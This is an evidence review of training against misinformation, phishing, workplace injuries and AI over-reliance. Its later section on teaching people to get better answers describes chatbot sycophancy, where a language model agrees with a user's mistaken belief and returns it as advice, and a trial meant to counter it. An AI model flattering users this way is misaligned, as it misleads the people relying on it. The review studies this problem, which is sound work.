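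*A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) describes how a warning about deception could lead people to catch more lies but also reject more true statements. People normally assume that others are telling the truth, and the warning weakens that assumption.

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports online experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in both false and accurate claims. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024) reports the same problem with tips on judging cancer news, where rejecting a true story could mean ignoring good medical advice.

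The damage depends on how much false news people see. Hoes told the University of Zurich that reliable news is still much more common than misinformation in many Western democracies. Suppose the reader in the example sees 1,000 stories, of which only 50 are false. The course would keep the reader from believing 5 false stories, but it would also lead them to reject 95 more true ones.

Guess and colleagues had anticipated this objection and used records of Americans' web browsing to estimate the net effect. They calculated that the tips would raise the share of stories people judge correctly from 62.9 to 64.6 per cent. False stories that people believe would fall from 6.1 to 4.9 per cent of everything they read. The result is better than in the example because the tips mainly lowered trust in less familiar outlets, while Americans get most of their news from well-known ones. The gain is still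 small, and it was calculated rather than observed in people reading the news.

Some courses seem to avoid the side effect. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024) describes a Hungarian trial that encouraged people to see themselves as their family's expert on misinformation. Four weeks later, participants believed less fake political news and just as much real news. Discernment improved by 0.21 standard deviations on a conventional statistical test, although a second method did not support that gain.

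### The argument over an inoculation game

More than a million people have played *Bad News*, a free online game in which players gain followers by spreading misinformation. They learn six techniques, such as impersonating people and inventing conspiracies. In early evaluations, players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing, which the game's designers took as a sign that it worked.

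Critics object to how researchers score people's ratings of headlines. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) argue in *Re-examining the bad news game* that researchers must separate discrimination (how well people tell true from false) from response bias (how readily they believe anything). Scores that ignore the ratings of true headlines mix the two, and subtracting the average rating of false headlines from that of true ones doesn't always separate them.

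A trusting reader might believe 93 of 100 true headlines and 69 of 100 false ones, a gap of 24. Suppose a lesson teaches this reader only to demand more plausibility before believing any headline. If plausibility follows the usual bell curves, the reader might now believe 69 of the true headlines and 31 of the false ones. The gap has grown to 38, although the reader is no better at picking the true headline from a pair. Raising the standard ruled out more false headlines than true ones because most of the true ones were well above the old standard.

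To avoid this, the critics use ROC analysis, which compares how many true and false headlines a person accepts at every possible standard, from very trusting to very strict. The resulting score is the chance that the person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, so it doesn't change when someone merely becomes stricter.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had already rescored all the available data on *Bad News* in this way. In all but two cases, the game made players more sceptical without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones. One exception was the first evaluation, in which the true headlines were so well known that hardly anyone doubted them. The other was a study of 1,002 people in India, in which this ability improved by 0.45 standard deviations.

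The Indian participants had all seen one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set might just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indians and swapped the sets for about half of them. They found no gain, and this time players didn't become more sceptical either. The study was too small to rule out a slight benefit, and each test contained only two true headlines. But the critics have the stronger case, because the best result in the game's favour disappeared after a simple check. Another team found that the game improved discrimination when players also did exercises with feedback, but only by 0.06 standard deviations.

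The same criticism could apply to the course in Bihar. Its students trusted nearly everything at the start, and almost all of them believed the true stories, such as one about smoking causing lung cancer. Applying a stricter standard to every story would therefore have been enough to widen the gap between their belief in true and false ones. Amar and colleagues found slightly more scepticism towards true stories just after the course, which they consider an acceptable trade-off in a country where well-known news channels have shown video game clips as footage of war.

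The four-month follow-up is more reassuring. Belief in false political stories was 0.31 standard deviations lower among students who had taken the course than among those who hadn't, while belief in true ones was only 0.01 lower. The course seems to have helped students tell true stories from false ones, unless the true political stories were also too obvious to doubt.

### Skill or motivation?

People may already be better at judging news than course designers assume. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) combined studies of how 194,438 people in 40 countries judge news, with or without training. They rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, which is a reason to be careful about courses that make people more skeptical of news.

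But being asked about accuracy makes people more careful, and they may not use the skill at home. The review therefore suggests working on people's motivation and surroundings instead of teaching them to spot false news, for example by prompting them to think about accuracy. *The Potential for Media Literacy to Combat Misinformation* (Anstead, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of research and similarly favours methods that get people to think consciously about what they read.

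The average across 40 countries doesn't describe everyone, though. In some cases, students in Bihar accepted false health claims as readily as true ones, probably in large part because they lacked knowledge. Designing a course for them around the habits of American survey participants would be a mistake, as would the reverse.

### What people do after the lesson

Most of the evidence on sharing comes from asking people what they would share. Roozenbeek and colleagues found that their cartoons improved people's stated willingness to share honest posts over manipulative ones by 0.10 to 0.34 standard deviations, though not every cartoon had a clear effect. The Bihar course improved the same kind of choice by 0.21 standard deviations. After seeing Facebook's tips, Americans said they were more willing to share mainstream news and less willing to share heavily slanted stories, but their willingness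 to share false stories did not clearly change. Guess and colleagues asked about accuracy immediately before asking about sharing, which may itself have made people more careful.

Guess and colleagues could also see which websites some of their American participants visited. The tips had no measurable effect on visits to false news sites, mainstream news sites or fact-checkers. This is the most direct evidence on real behaviour in any of these trials, and it is discouraging, although a few minutes' reading was unlikely to change people's browsing habits.

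In Bihar, students could enter a lottery for a subscription to either a serious newspaper or a popular entertainment magazine, and could volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to help dispel rumours in a crisis. The course had no overall effect on these choices. Boys became more willing to act against misinformation but girls did not, perhaps because it is harder for girls to confront people or take on public roles. Students who had taken the course were no more willing to correct a friend, though they were less likely to say they would pass on a friend's false story.

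None of the trials shows that fewer people came to harm. Amar and colleagues wanted to check whether more students got vaccinated but couldn't get the records. Badrinathan didn't measure whether anyone in Gaya used the image search again after the fieldworker left. Some failed trials may also have gone unpublished, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association. It describes a review of health literacy programmes outside schools that found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles.

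### Mandates that nobody has evaluated

New Jersey was the first American state to require media literacy teaching from kindergarten onwards, and California and Estonia have made similar efforts. Amar and colleagues searched for credible evaluations of programmes like these and found none. They write that researchers had never tested the model that governments were adopting. This is slightly overstated because it overlooks the lessons in Nebraska, although the evidence from those lessons is about the effect of a course, not of a law requiring one.

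The Bihar study doesn't test compulsory teaching, because every student had agreed to join a free government programme before the researchers chose the villages. The organisers also avoided problems an ordinary school would face. They picked 50 teachers from 400 applicants, including journalists and professional fact-checkers, because local schoolteachers were overworked and often absent. Staff reminded families about classes, inspectors made surprise visits, and students who finished earned a certificate. The comparison group took English classes with different teachers, so some of the effect may come from better teaching rather than the subject.

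The programme cost about $4.84 a student. Amar and colleagues estimate that this would drop below $1 if existing schoolteachers gave the lessons and the curriculum were free. A government would probably choose this cheaper version, but nobody has tested it. The researchers also say it is unclear whether the results would hold in ordinary state schools elsewhere in India.

Finland's long experience is hard to learn from because its schools teach media literacy to everyone, leaving few untaught Finns of the same age for comparison. Lessons placed within other subjects can also go untaught, as many American personal finance lessons did. Researchers have a better chance of finding an answer in New Jersey. They could test its pupils and those in neighbouring states over several years, much as economists compared credit scores. The test would have to include true stories as well as false ones.

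## Does mandatory workplace training prevent costly mistakes?

Compulsory training against scam emails prevents few mistakes. At a California hospital system, staff fell for fake scam emails about equally often whether they had taken the yearly course last month or a year ago. A short lesson after each mistake reduced clicking by less than two percentage points. At a Swiss company, a stern email worked about as well as the lesson. Safety training in other kinds of work has clearer effects on behavior than on injury rates.

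Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link, opening an infected file or typing in a password. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports that one series of attacks in 2022 and 2023 cost the casino company MGM Resorts an estimated $100 million. Laws such as HIPAA, which protects American health records, require employers to train their staff in security.

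Phishing training is the closest precedent for Article 4 of the EU's AI Act. Employers have to provide it and can use completion records to show that they did, but the mistakes it is meant to prevent happen weeks or months later, when employees are hurrying through full inboxes. A clerk approving a queue of AI summaries is in much the same position. One difference is that phishing emails, unlike AI errors, are designed to fool people.

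Phishing is also unusually easy to study. An employer can send harmless fake messages to thousands of people during their normal work and record who clicks, so researchers don't have to rely on quizzes.

### The yearly course

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, from doctors to accountants. For eight months in 2023, each employee received one fake phishing email a month from a set of ten. Employees also had to take a yearly online security course, with videos and quizzes that dealt heavily with phishing.

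Employees had joined at different times, so in any month some had just finished the course and others had finished it almost a year earlier. If the course helped and its effect wore off, those who had just finished should have clicked less. But the researchers found no significant relationship between clicking and time since the course, even after allowing for which email people received and how often they had clicked before. Employees who were overdue for the course did no worse than those who had finished it within the past month.

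This result is a correlation, because the hospital system didn't exempt anyone from the course for an experiment. The comparison can also detect only a benefit that fades, so the results would have looked the same if the course had made everyone slightly more careful permanently. A permanent benefit is unlikely, though, because in earlier studies people's scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within about five months.

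Rozema and Davis tested a compulsory course in a randomised trial at an American financial technology firm. About 6,000 employees watched videos and took a quiz, and another 6,000 also practised on sample emails. The firm checked that both groups finished. A control group of 462 did not take the course until the study ended. Within three months of the training, everyone received one fake email, and 10.5 per cent of the trained staff clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of the control group. The practice exercises made no clear difference.

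This phishing trial resembles Article 4 more closely than any other, but its control group was small because the firm needed nearly everyone trained to meet its legal duties. As a result, the true effect could be anything from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one 3.5 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. In a preliminary poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), interactive training increased the reporting of suspicious emails by 37 per cent. In the full paper, 9.9 per cent of the interactive-training group reported the email, compared with 8.9 per cent of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

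### A lesson straight after the mistake

Many employers also show staff a lesson as soon as they click on a fake email, on the theory that people learn best right after making a mistake. Ho's team tested this in a randomised trial that divided the hospital employees into five groups of nearly 4,000 each. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other groups saw a page of general tips, an interactive exercise, or a version of one of these built around the email they had just fallen for.

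On average, the groups with lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, in which about 14 per cent of people clicked on a typical email. The lessons therefore prevented about one click in eight. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the choice of email mattered far more than the lesson, as these five examples show:

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four groups with lessons |
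|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Preventing one in eight clicks on phishing emails helps little if an attacker needs only one click. If a criminal emails 20 people who each have a 13.8 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95 per cent. If training reduces each person's chance to 12 per cent, the chance that at least one clicks is still about 92 per cent. Partly for this reason, UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends spending on technical protection instead, such as password managers that won't fill in a password on a fake site. AI errors more often cause harm individually, so preventing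 an eighth of them could help more.

The lessons had little chance to work. Only people who clicked saw one, and in a typical month about a tenth of the staff did. The rest were still at risk, since 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once by the eighth month. More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24 per cent of them. Boredom with the programme doesn't seem to be the reason, because people were no less likely to finish a repeat lesson than their first.

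Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who were shown one but didn't finish. The researchers assigned the lessons but didn't control who finished them, and someone who answers every question when they could close the page is probably more careful with email as well. The difference therefore doesn't show that requiring everyone to finish would reduce clicks.

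Ho and colleagues reply that if careful people were the whole explanation, those who finished a page of tips should also have clicked less afterwards, and they didn't. This is some evidence that the exercise itself helped. But people could finish the page of tips by pressing a button at the bottom, while they had to answer every question to finish the exercise, so finishing the exercise may be a much better sign of a careful person. The researchers leave the question open. Settling it would take a trial that requires some people to finish and leaves others free to close the page.

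### Lesson or reminder?

In the largest earlier trial, lessons seemed to make employees more vulnerable to phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a lesson if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That group took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

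A survey afterwards suggested that the lesson gave people a false sense of security. Among those who remembered it, 43 per cent said seeing the page made them feel safe, and 40 per cent thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this evidence is weak. In the same trial, a short warning at the top of the fake emails reduced dangerous actions by two-thirds.

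*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) then tested which part of the training has an effect. The researchers sent three fake emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company and varied what happened after a mistake. Some people saw a lesson. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another mistake would mean compulsory training. The table covers people who entered their login details at least once.

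| Response to a mistake | Entered details twice | Entered details three times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Immediate lesson | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Lesson the next morning | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Stern email, no immediate lesson | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Immediate lesson and stern email | 13.3% | 0.7% |

All four responses reduced repeat mistakes, and the stern email did at least as well as the immediate lesson. The researchers concluded that people benefited from the reminder, not the content. Their interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost nobody had read the lesson, and the few who did read it said they already knew the advice. One person who had clicked on all three emails said that was just their way of working.

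However, the stern email was both a reminder and a threat, so the trial can't separate the effect of being reminded from the effect of fearing the manager. The company also gave all its staff yearly refresher training, so the results show only that one more lesson added little for people who had already been taught.

People who made a second mistake after a stern email had to take the compulsory lesson, with no detectable benefit. Only about 20 people were in that position in the group the researchers analysed, far too few to settle the question. (The company also tried offering a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email. It made no difference.)

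The timing of the tests may explain why lessons helped in the second trial and not the first. The second company sent its fake emails a few weeks apart, while the first sent eight over 15 months. If a lesson acts as a reminder that fades after a few weeks, its effect would show up only in the second trial.

The best evidence in favour of lessons also comes from a short trial. Bender, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing feedback*, sent two fake emails, two weeks apart, to about 10,800 employees of a health company in Florida. Among people who clicked on the first email, 40 per cent of those who immediately saw feedback and tips clicked on the second, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw nothing. Among people who ignored the first email, 20 per cent of those who got a message congratulating them and asking them to report such emails clicked on the second, compared with 22 per cent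 of those who got no message. The message also increased the share who reported the second email, from 7 to 10 per cent.

The ten-point improvement applies only to the people who clicked the first time, fewer than one in ten employees. Across the whole workforce, the two improvements come to about 2.5 points, which is close to San Diego's 1.7. Bender and colleagues didn't test anyone again later, and they can't say whether people had learned something or were afraid of being caught again.

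Neither of these trials measured whether training made people ignore genuine emails, the equivalent of under-reliance on AI. This problem could be substantial, since nearly half of the 7,191 real emails that staff reported as suspicious in the 15-month trial were harmless.

### Why studies without a control group look better

The Florida trial shows how an employer can greatly overestimate the effect of its own training. Among people who clicked on the first email, 40 per cent of those who then saw feedback clicked on the second one two weeks later. Without a control group, the company might have credited the feedback with the whole drop from 100 to 40 per cent. But half of the people who saw no feedback also avoided the second email, so the feedback accounts for only 10 of the 60 points. Many of those who click once were just unlucky or busy that day.

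Changes in the emails can mislead an employer just as much. Suppose a hospital starts its programme with the email about vacation policy, which fooled 31 per cent of staff in San Diego, and ends the year with the one about Outlook passwords, which fooled 2 per cent. The click rate would fall by more than 90 per cent even if nobody had learned anything.

These problems make some favourable studies hard to interpret. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers more than 2.9 million simulated phishing emails at six hospitals and links repeated campaigns to lower odds of clicking. Chance is not the main worry with a sample that large, but sample size doesn't show what staff would have done without the campaigns. Hillman, Harel and Toch studied about 5,000 people at an Israeli financial institution for *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness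 Training on an Enterprise Scale* (2023) and also concluded that training can help, but Ho's team points out that the study had no true control group.

Laboratory studies have a different weakness, which is that volunteers pay attention to the training. In one study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on a training game, whereas few of the hospital employees in San Diego spent even a minute on a lesson.

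An employer can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that its training does harm. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake-email campaigns at an American university where everyone who clicked saw a lesson. About 20 per cent of the people who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next, compared with 9 per cent of those who hadn't clicked. This gap partly reflects who saw the lesson, since it went only to people who had just made a mistake. Once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between employees and for their past behaviour, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to between 1.4 and 7.1.

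Some increase in risk remained after people clicked and received a lesson. The study had no comparison group of people who clicked but received no lesson, so it could not show whether the click or the lesson was responsible. The increase largely disappeared after lessons that explained how to report an email, or how such emails play on emotions and mental shortcuts. This is a useful lead for course designers, but each campaign had only one lesson page, so the finding depends on comparing 17 pages that also differed in other ways.

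### Safety training and injuries

Employers have long taught workers to avoid physical accidents. Robson and colleagues' 2012 review of 22 randomised trials found strong evidence that health and safety training changes how workers behave, but not enough evidence to say whether it prevents injuries or illness.

Later reviews are sometimes more optimistic. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a review of safety education for young workers, concludes that active teaching significantly reduces accidents. Its most striking evidence is a French study of 755 young workers, in which those who had learned about safety at school had about half the injury rate of the others. But the study followed people without assigning them to lessons, so differences in their jobs or employers may explain the result. Other results in the review concern safety awareness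 and motivation, which are less direct evidence about accidents.

*Impact assessment of e-trainings in occupational safety and health* (Barati Jozan, Daneshvar Ghorbani and colleagues, 2023) calls online safety training one of the most effective ways to prevent accidents, but this claim is background to the review, not one of its findings.

Injuries, like serious AI errors, are so rare that a trial needs many people to detect a modest reduction. Researchers can reach large numbers by comparing whole companies, but usually without random assignment. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* includes a Spanish study that compared 556 companies that had adopted an injury prevention programme with 633 that hadn't, and followed them for more than three years. The reviewers still rated it low quality. Companies that adopt such a programme may differ from the rest in many ways,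 including how many accidents they had before.

Safer behaviour can protect workers even when studies don't show fewer injuries. A worker who starts wearing a harness is better protected, even if no trial is large enough to detect the effect on injuries. But some training changes behaviour that rarely affects whether anyone gets hurt, so an employer can't tell whether training prevents injuries just by seeing that workers behave differently.

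### What training records can prove

A completion record can prove that a named person finished a course. If the employer also keeps the course materials, it can show whether the course covered the tools staff use. This may satisfy a regulator under Article 4.

Training completion records are much less useful for predicting what people will do. In an average month, 84 per cent of UC San Diego Health's employees were up to date with their yearly course. A manager could have used the records to remind the other 16 per cent, but not to work out who was likely to click on a phishing link. Employees recorded as having completed the course may only have pressed the button at the bottom of a page.

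Test results are better evidence, as long as the employer doesn't choose an easy test. At the financial technology firm, 7 per cent of staff clicked on the fake emails that were easy to spot and 15 per cent on the hard ones. Rozema and Davis warn that a company with a target click rate of around 2 per cent can reach it by sending emails that don't resemble a sophisticated attack. An employer could also make an AI test too easy, by planting errors as obvious as the "Health Hospital" in "Health City" that appeared in the English patient's record, and then report that its staff catch nearly all of them.

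A firm could test whether its course works by running a small trial at little extra cost. Few employers can train everyone in the same week, so they could randomly choose who goes first and test both groups before the second group starts the course. Rozema and Davis's control group took the same course after the study ended, which kept the firm within its rules. For AI training, the test should include correct AI output as well as output with planted errors.

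## Does AI literacy training change how people rely on AI?

AI literacy training can change how people use AI, but there is little good evidence that it helps them tell AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In Estonia, pupils who read a short lesson rejected many more of ChatGPT's correct answers and still accepted about half of its wrong ones. French pupils seemed to become more selective after a practical workshop, but the comparison was less fair. In Pakistan, doctors with 20 hours of training still did worse on written cases when the AI's advice contained errors.

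Several of these trials had fewer than 100 participants, and nearly all used tasks set by researchers. The phishing trials, by contrast, tested thousands of employees in their own inboxes.

### A short text and a practical workshop

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, and the pupils decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Before the puzzles, 19 randomly chosen pupils spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths.

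Pupils who had read the lesson accepted 48.7 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8 per cent of the right answers, compared with 19.1 per cent in the control group, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance. The lesson seems to have nearly doubled under-reliance without clearly reducing over-reliance.

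Puppart and Aru suggest that the lesson may not have taught pupils much about AI's errors. Those who read it felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, which pupils may have known already. The lesson also didn't slow pupils down, as both groups took about 1.6 minutes to decide whether to use an answer. More time might not have helped, because pupils who spent longer on the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on the right answers rejected more.

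Turning down a wrong answer was also only half the job. The pupils did this 69 times and then solved the puzzle themselves only 22 times, although the puzzles came from a contest for 13- and 14-year-olds. Overall they got 43 per cent of the puzzles right, when accepting everything ChatGPT suggested would have earned them 50 per cent. (The design made this worse, because a pupil who rejected a right answer could not choose it afterwards.)

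The researchers excluded five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson. This is understandable in a study of what the lesson can do, but an employer would have recorded those five as trained. Excluding them also makes the randomized comparison less reliable if the researchers kept similarly careless pupils in the control group.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. Chiang and Yin found that a short warning about an AI model's weakness on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, and Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. Those experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. The Estonian trial is too small to overturn their results, but it shows that we can't assume a short text will work.

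*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer and more practical lesson at a French middle school. In a two-hour workshop, pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt (a request typed into a chatbot) would get a good answer, tried it, and improved it if necessary.

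Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to help solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Other classes did the same exercise without the workshop. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for the other pupils. When they accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, against 10.3, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

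The table compares the two studies. A wider gap means pupils were better at accepting good AI output and rejecting bad output.

| | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia: right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Estonia: wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Estonia: gap | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |
| France: good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| France: poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
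| France: gap | 12.5 points | 22.9 points |

The gap shrank in Estonia and grew in France. Practice may be part of the reason, as it seemed to be in health education, but the growth in France could be due to chance. The French comparison is also less reliable. The school's timetable determined which classes had the workshop, and nobody measured the pupils' ability in science beforehand. Of the 162 pupils who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 didn't finish the problems. Workshop pupils had to turn up twice to be counted, while the others had to turn up only once, which would tend to leave keener pupils in the workshop group.

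Spotting a vague prompt is also a different skill from spotting a false answer. Clerc and colleagues found that the workshop pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers depended more on whether the prompt was good. But they didn't teach pupils to check facts against an outside source, or test whether they could. Hall needed to do that kind of checking on the cases in the Alabama brief.

### What extra doubt costs

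The Estonian figures can be used to estimate when such a lesson would be worth giving. Suppose an AI tool gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people make each kind of mistake as often as the pupils did. Without the lesson, they would reject 172 right answers and accept 56 wrong ones, misjudging 23 per cent of all answers. With the lesson, they would reject 331 right answers and accept 49 wrong ones, misjudging 38 per cent.

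The lesson prevents 7 mistakes when the AI is wrong and causes 159 when it is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the lesson is worth giving only when 7.2 × (1 − p) is greater than 17.7 × p, where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right. That is true only if the AI is right less than about 29 per cent of the time, and few people would keep using a tool that was wrong so often.

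However, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are rarely equally harmful. The last column of the table shows how much more harmful accepting a wrong answer would have to be for the lesson to have a net benefit.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Mistakes per 1,000 answers, without the lesson | Mistakes per 1,000 answers, with the lesson | Cost ratio at which the lesson breaks even |
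|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 452 | 452 | 1 |
| 50% | 375 | 428 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 228 | 380 | 22 |
| 99% | 195 | 370 | About 240 |

A ratio of 22 is plausible for a lawyer checking citations, as Hall's case shows. But the ratio rises steeply as the AI improves, so a lesson that was worthwhile for an error-prone tool could do more harm than good with a more accurate one. People would probably adjust, though. The pupils used an AI that was wrong half the time, and they might have rejected fewer right answers from a better one.

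These figures are all uncertain because the study had only 36 pupils. The published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise in over-reliance, and with a 2- to 33-point rise in under-reliance. At the favourable end of both ranges, the lesson would reduce mistakes overall whenever the AI was right less than about 92 per cent of the time. At the unfavourable end, it would increase both kinds of mistake. An employer would do better to use its own staff's figures in the calculation.

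### Doctors who had already been trained

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Pakistani university LUMS, and colleagues ran two randomised trials with doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of the doctors got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose suggestions had no added errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

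The wrong advice probably lowered scores by more than 14 points on the cases where it appeared, because the overall scores also include three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors.

A lack of good advice, rather than automation bias, could explain some of the gap. In those three cases, only one group had good advice, so the other group's doctors might have scored lower even if they had ignored every error. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled. There is other evidence that bad advice misleads people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals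 whose accuracy fell below its usual level when the AI was wrong.

Qazi's other trial, which 58 doctors completed, tested whether AI helps trained doctors at all. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that those who could use GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 71 per cent, while those with only conventional resources scored 43 per cent. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. The doctors with GPT-4o gained far more from its right answers than they lost through its mistakes.

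But GPT-4o on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Those doctors may have rejected some correct advice, or never asked for it. According to LUMS, however, doctors did better than the AI in 31 per cent of cases, which involved warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed. Ideally, the training would have taught doctors to recognise those cases and defer to the AI more often in the rest.

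Neither trial can show what the training achieved, because every doctor had taken it. LUMS describes training in critical evaluation as essential, and the paper on access to GPT-4o also calls for more AI education. They may be right, but the trials varied advice and access, not training. Without the course, the 14-point gap might have been 30 points, or it might have been the same. To find out, researchers would need to give flawed and sound advice to untrained doctors as well. If flawed advice lowered scores by 20 points among untrained doctors and 14 among trained ones, the training would have reduced the drop by 6 points.

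An earlier trial is an imperfect substitute for the missing comparison. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had a language model alongside conventional resources with doctors who had only those resources. The language model didn't improve the doctors' accuracy, according to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. One explanation was that the doctors had too little experience with prompts, and the large gain in Pakistan seems to support it. But training could account for all of the difference between the two trials or none of it, because the Pakistani trial began a year later, with different doctors, at a time when AI was improving quickly. Its doctors also scored only 43 per cent without AI, which left a lot of room for AI to help.

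Experience in the subject seems to partly protect people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. That drop was about two-fifths smaller, and a short course on AI seems unlikely to help more than years of reading mammograms.

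Changes to the tool can also help trained people. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, accuracy cues beside ChatGPT's suggestions raised trained doctors' scores by 7.6 points. But the interface changes tested in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) affected how often people followed AI advice but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

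### Teaching people to get better answers

Some courses try to improve the AI's output, so that users have fewer errors to catch. One target is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. A user who mentions a mistaken belief in a prompt may get it back as advice and take that as confirmation.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested training meant to counter chatbot sycophancy. The participants were 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. They ranked items by importance for survival in an imagined emergency, first alone and then after discussing the task with GPT-4o. They did this twice before the training and twice after. Everyone watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out,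 ask for criticism and request evidence.

With the specific training, the odds that the AI would put a user's wrong item in the same position on its own list were about three-quarters lower than with the general tips. But the AI was about as likely as before to include the wrong item somewhere on the list, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Because both groups learned about sycophancy, the trial can't show the effect of that lesson alone. Still, accuracy did not clearly improve after the training in either group, which is not promising.

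Advice on using AI had clearer benefits at a Chilean university. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports two randomised trials with about 300 econometrics students, who all had access to a chatbot built from their course materials. Before the midterm, some students received three emails encouraging them to use it. The emails raised the share who used the chatbot by 11 percentage points but had no clear effect on grades.

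Before the final exam, a newly drawn group of students received three emails advising them to treat the chatbot as a tutor that explains each step, ask it for practice questions and feedback, and verify its answers. Exam results improved by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the share who passed rose by nearly 13 percentage points, from 65 per cent. This second set of emails also increased use by 11 points, so extra use alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Any extra effort for the final would apply to both groups, so it wouldn't explain the difference between them. In the control group, 35 per cent reported having seen the guidance, so the true benefit of reading it may be larger.

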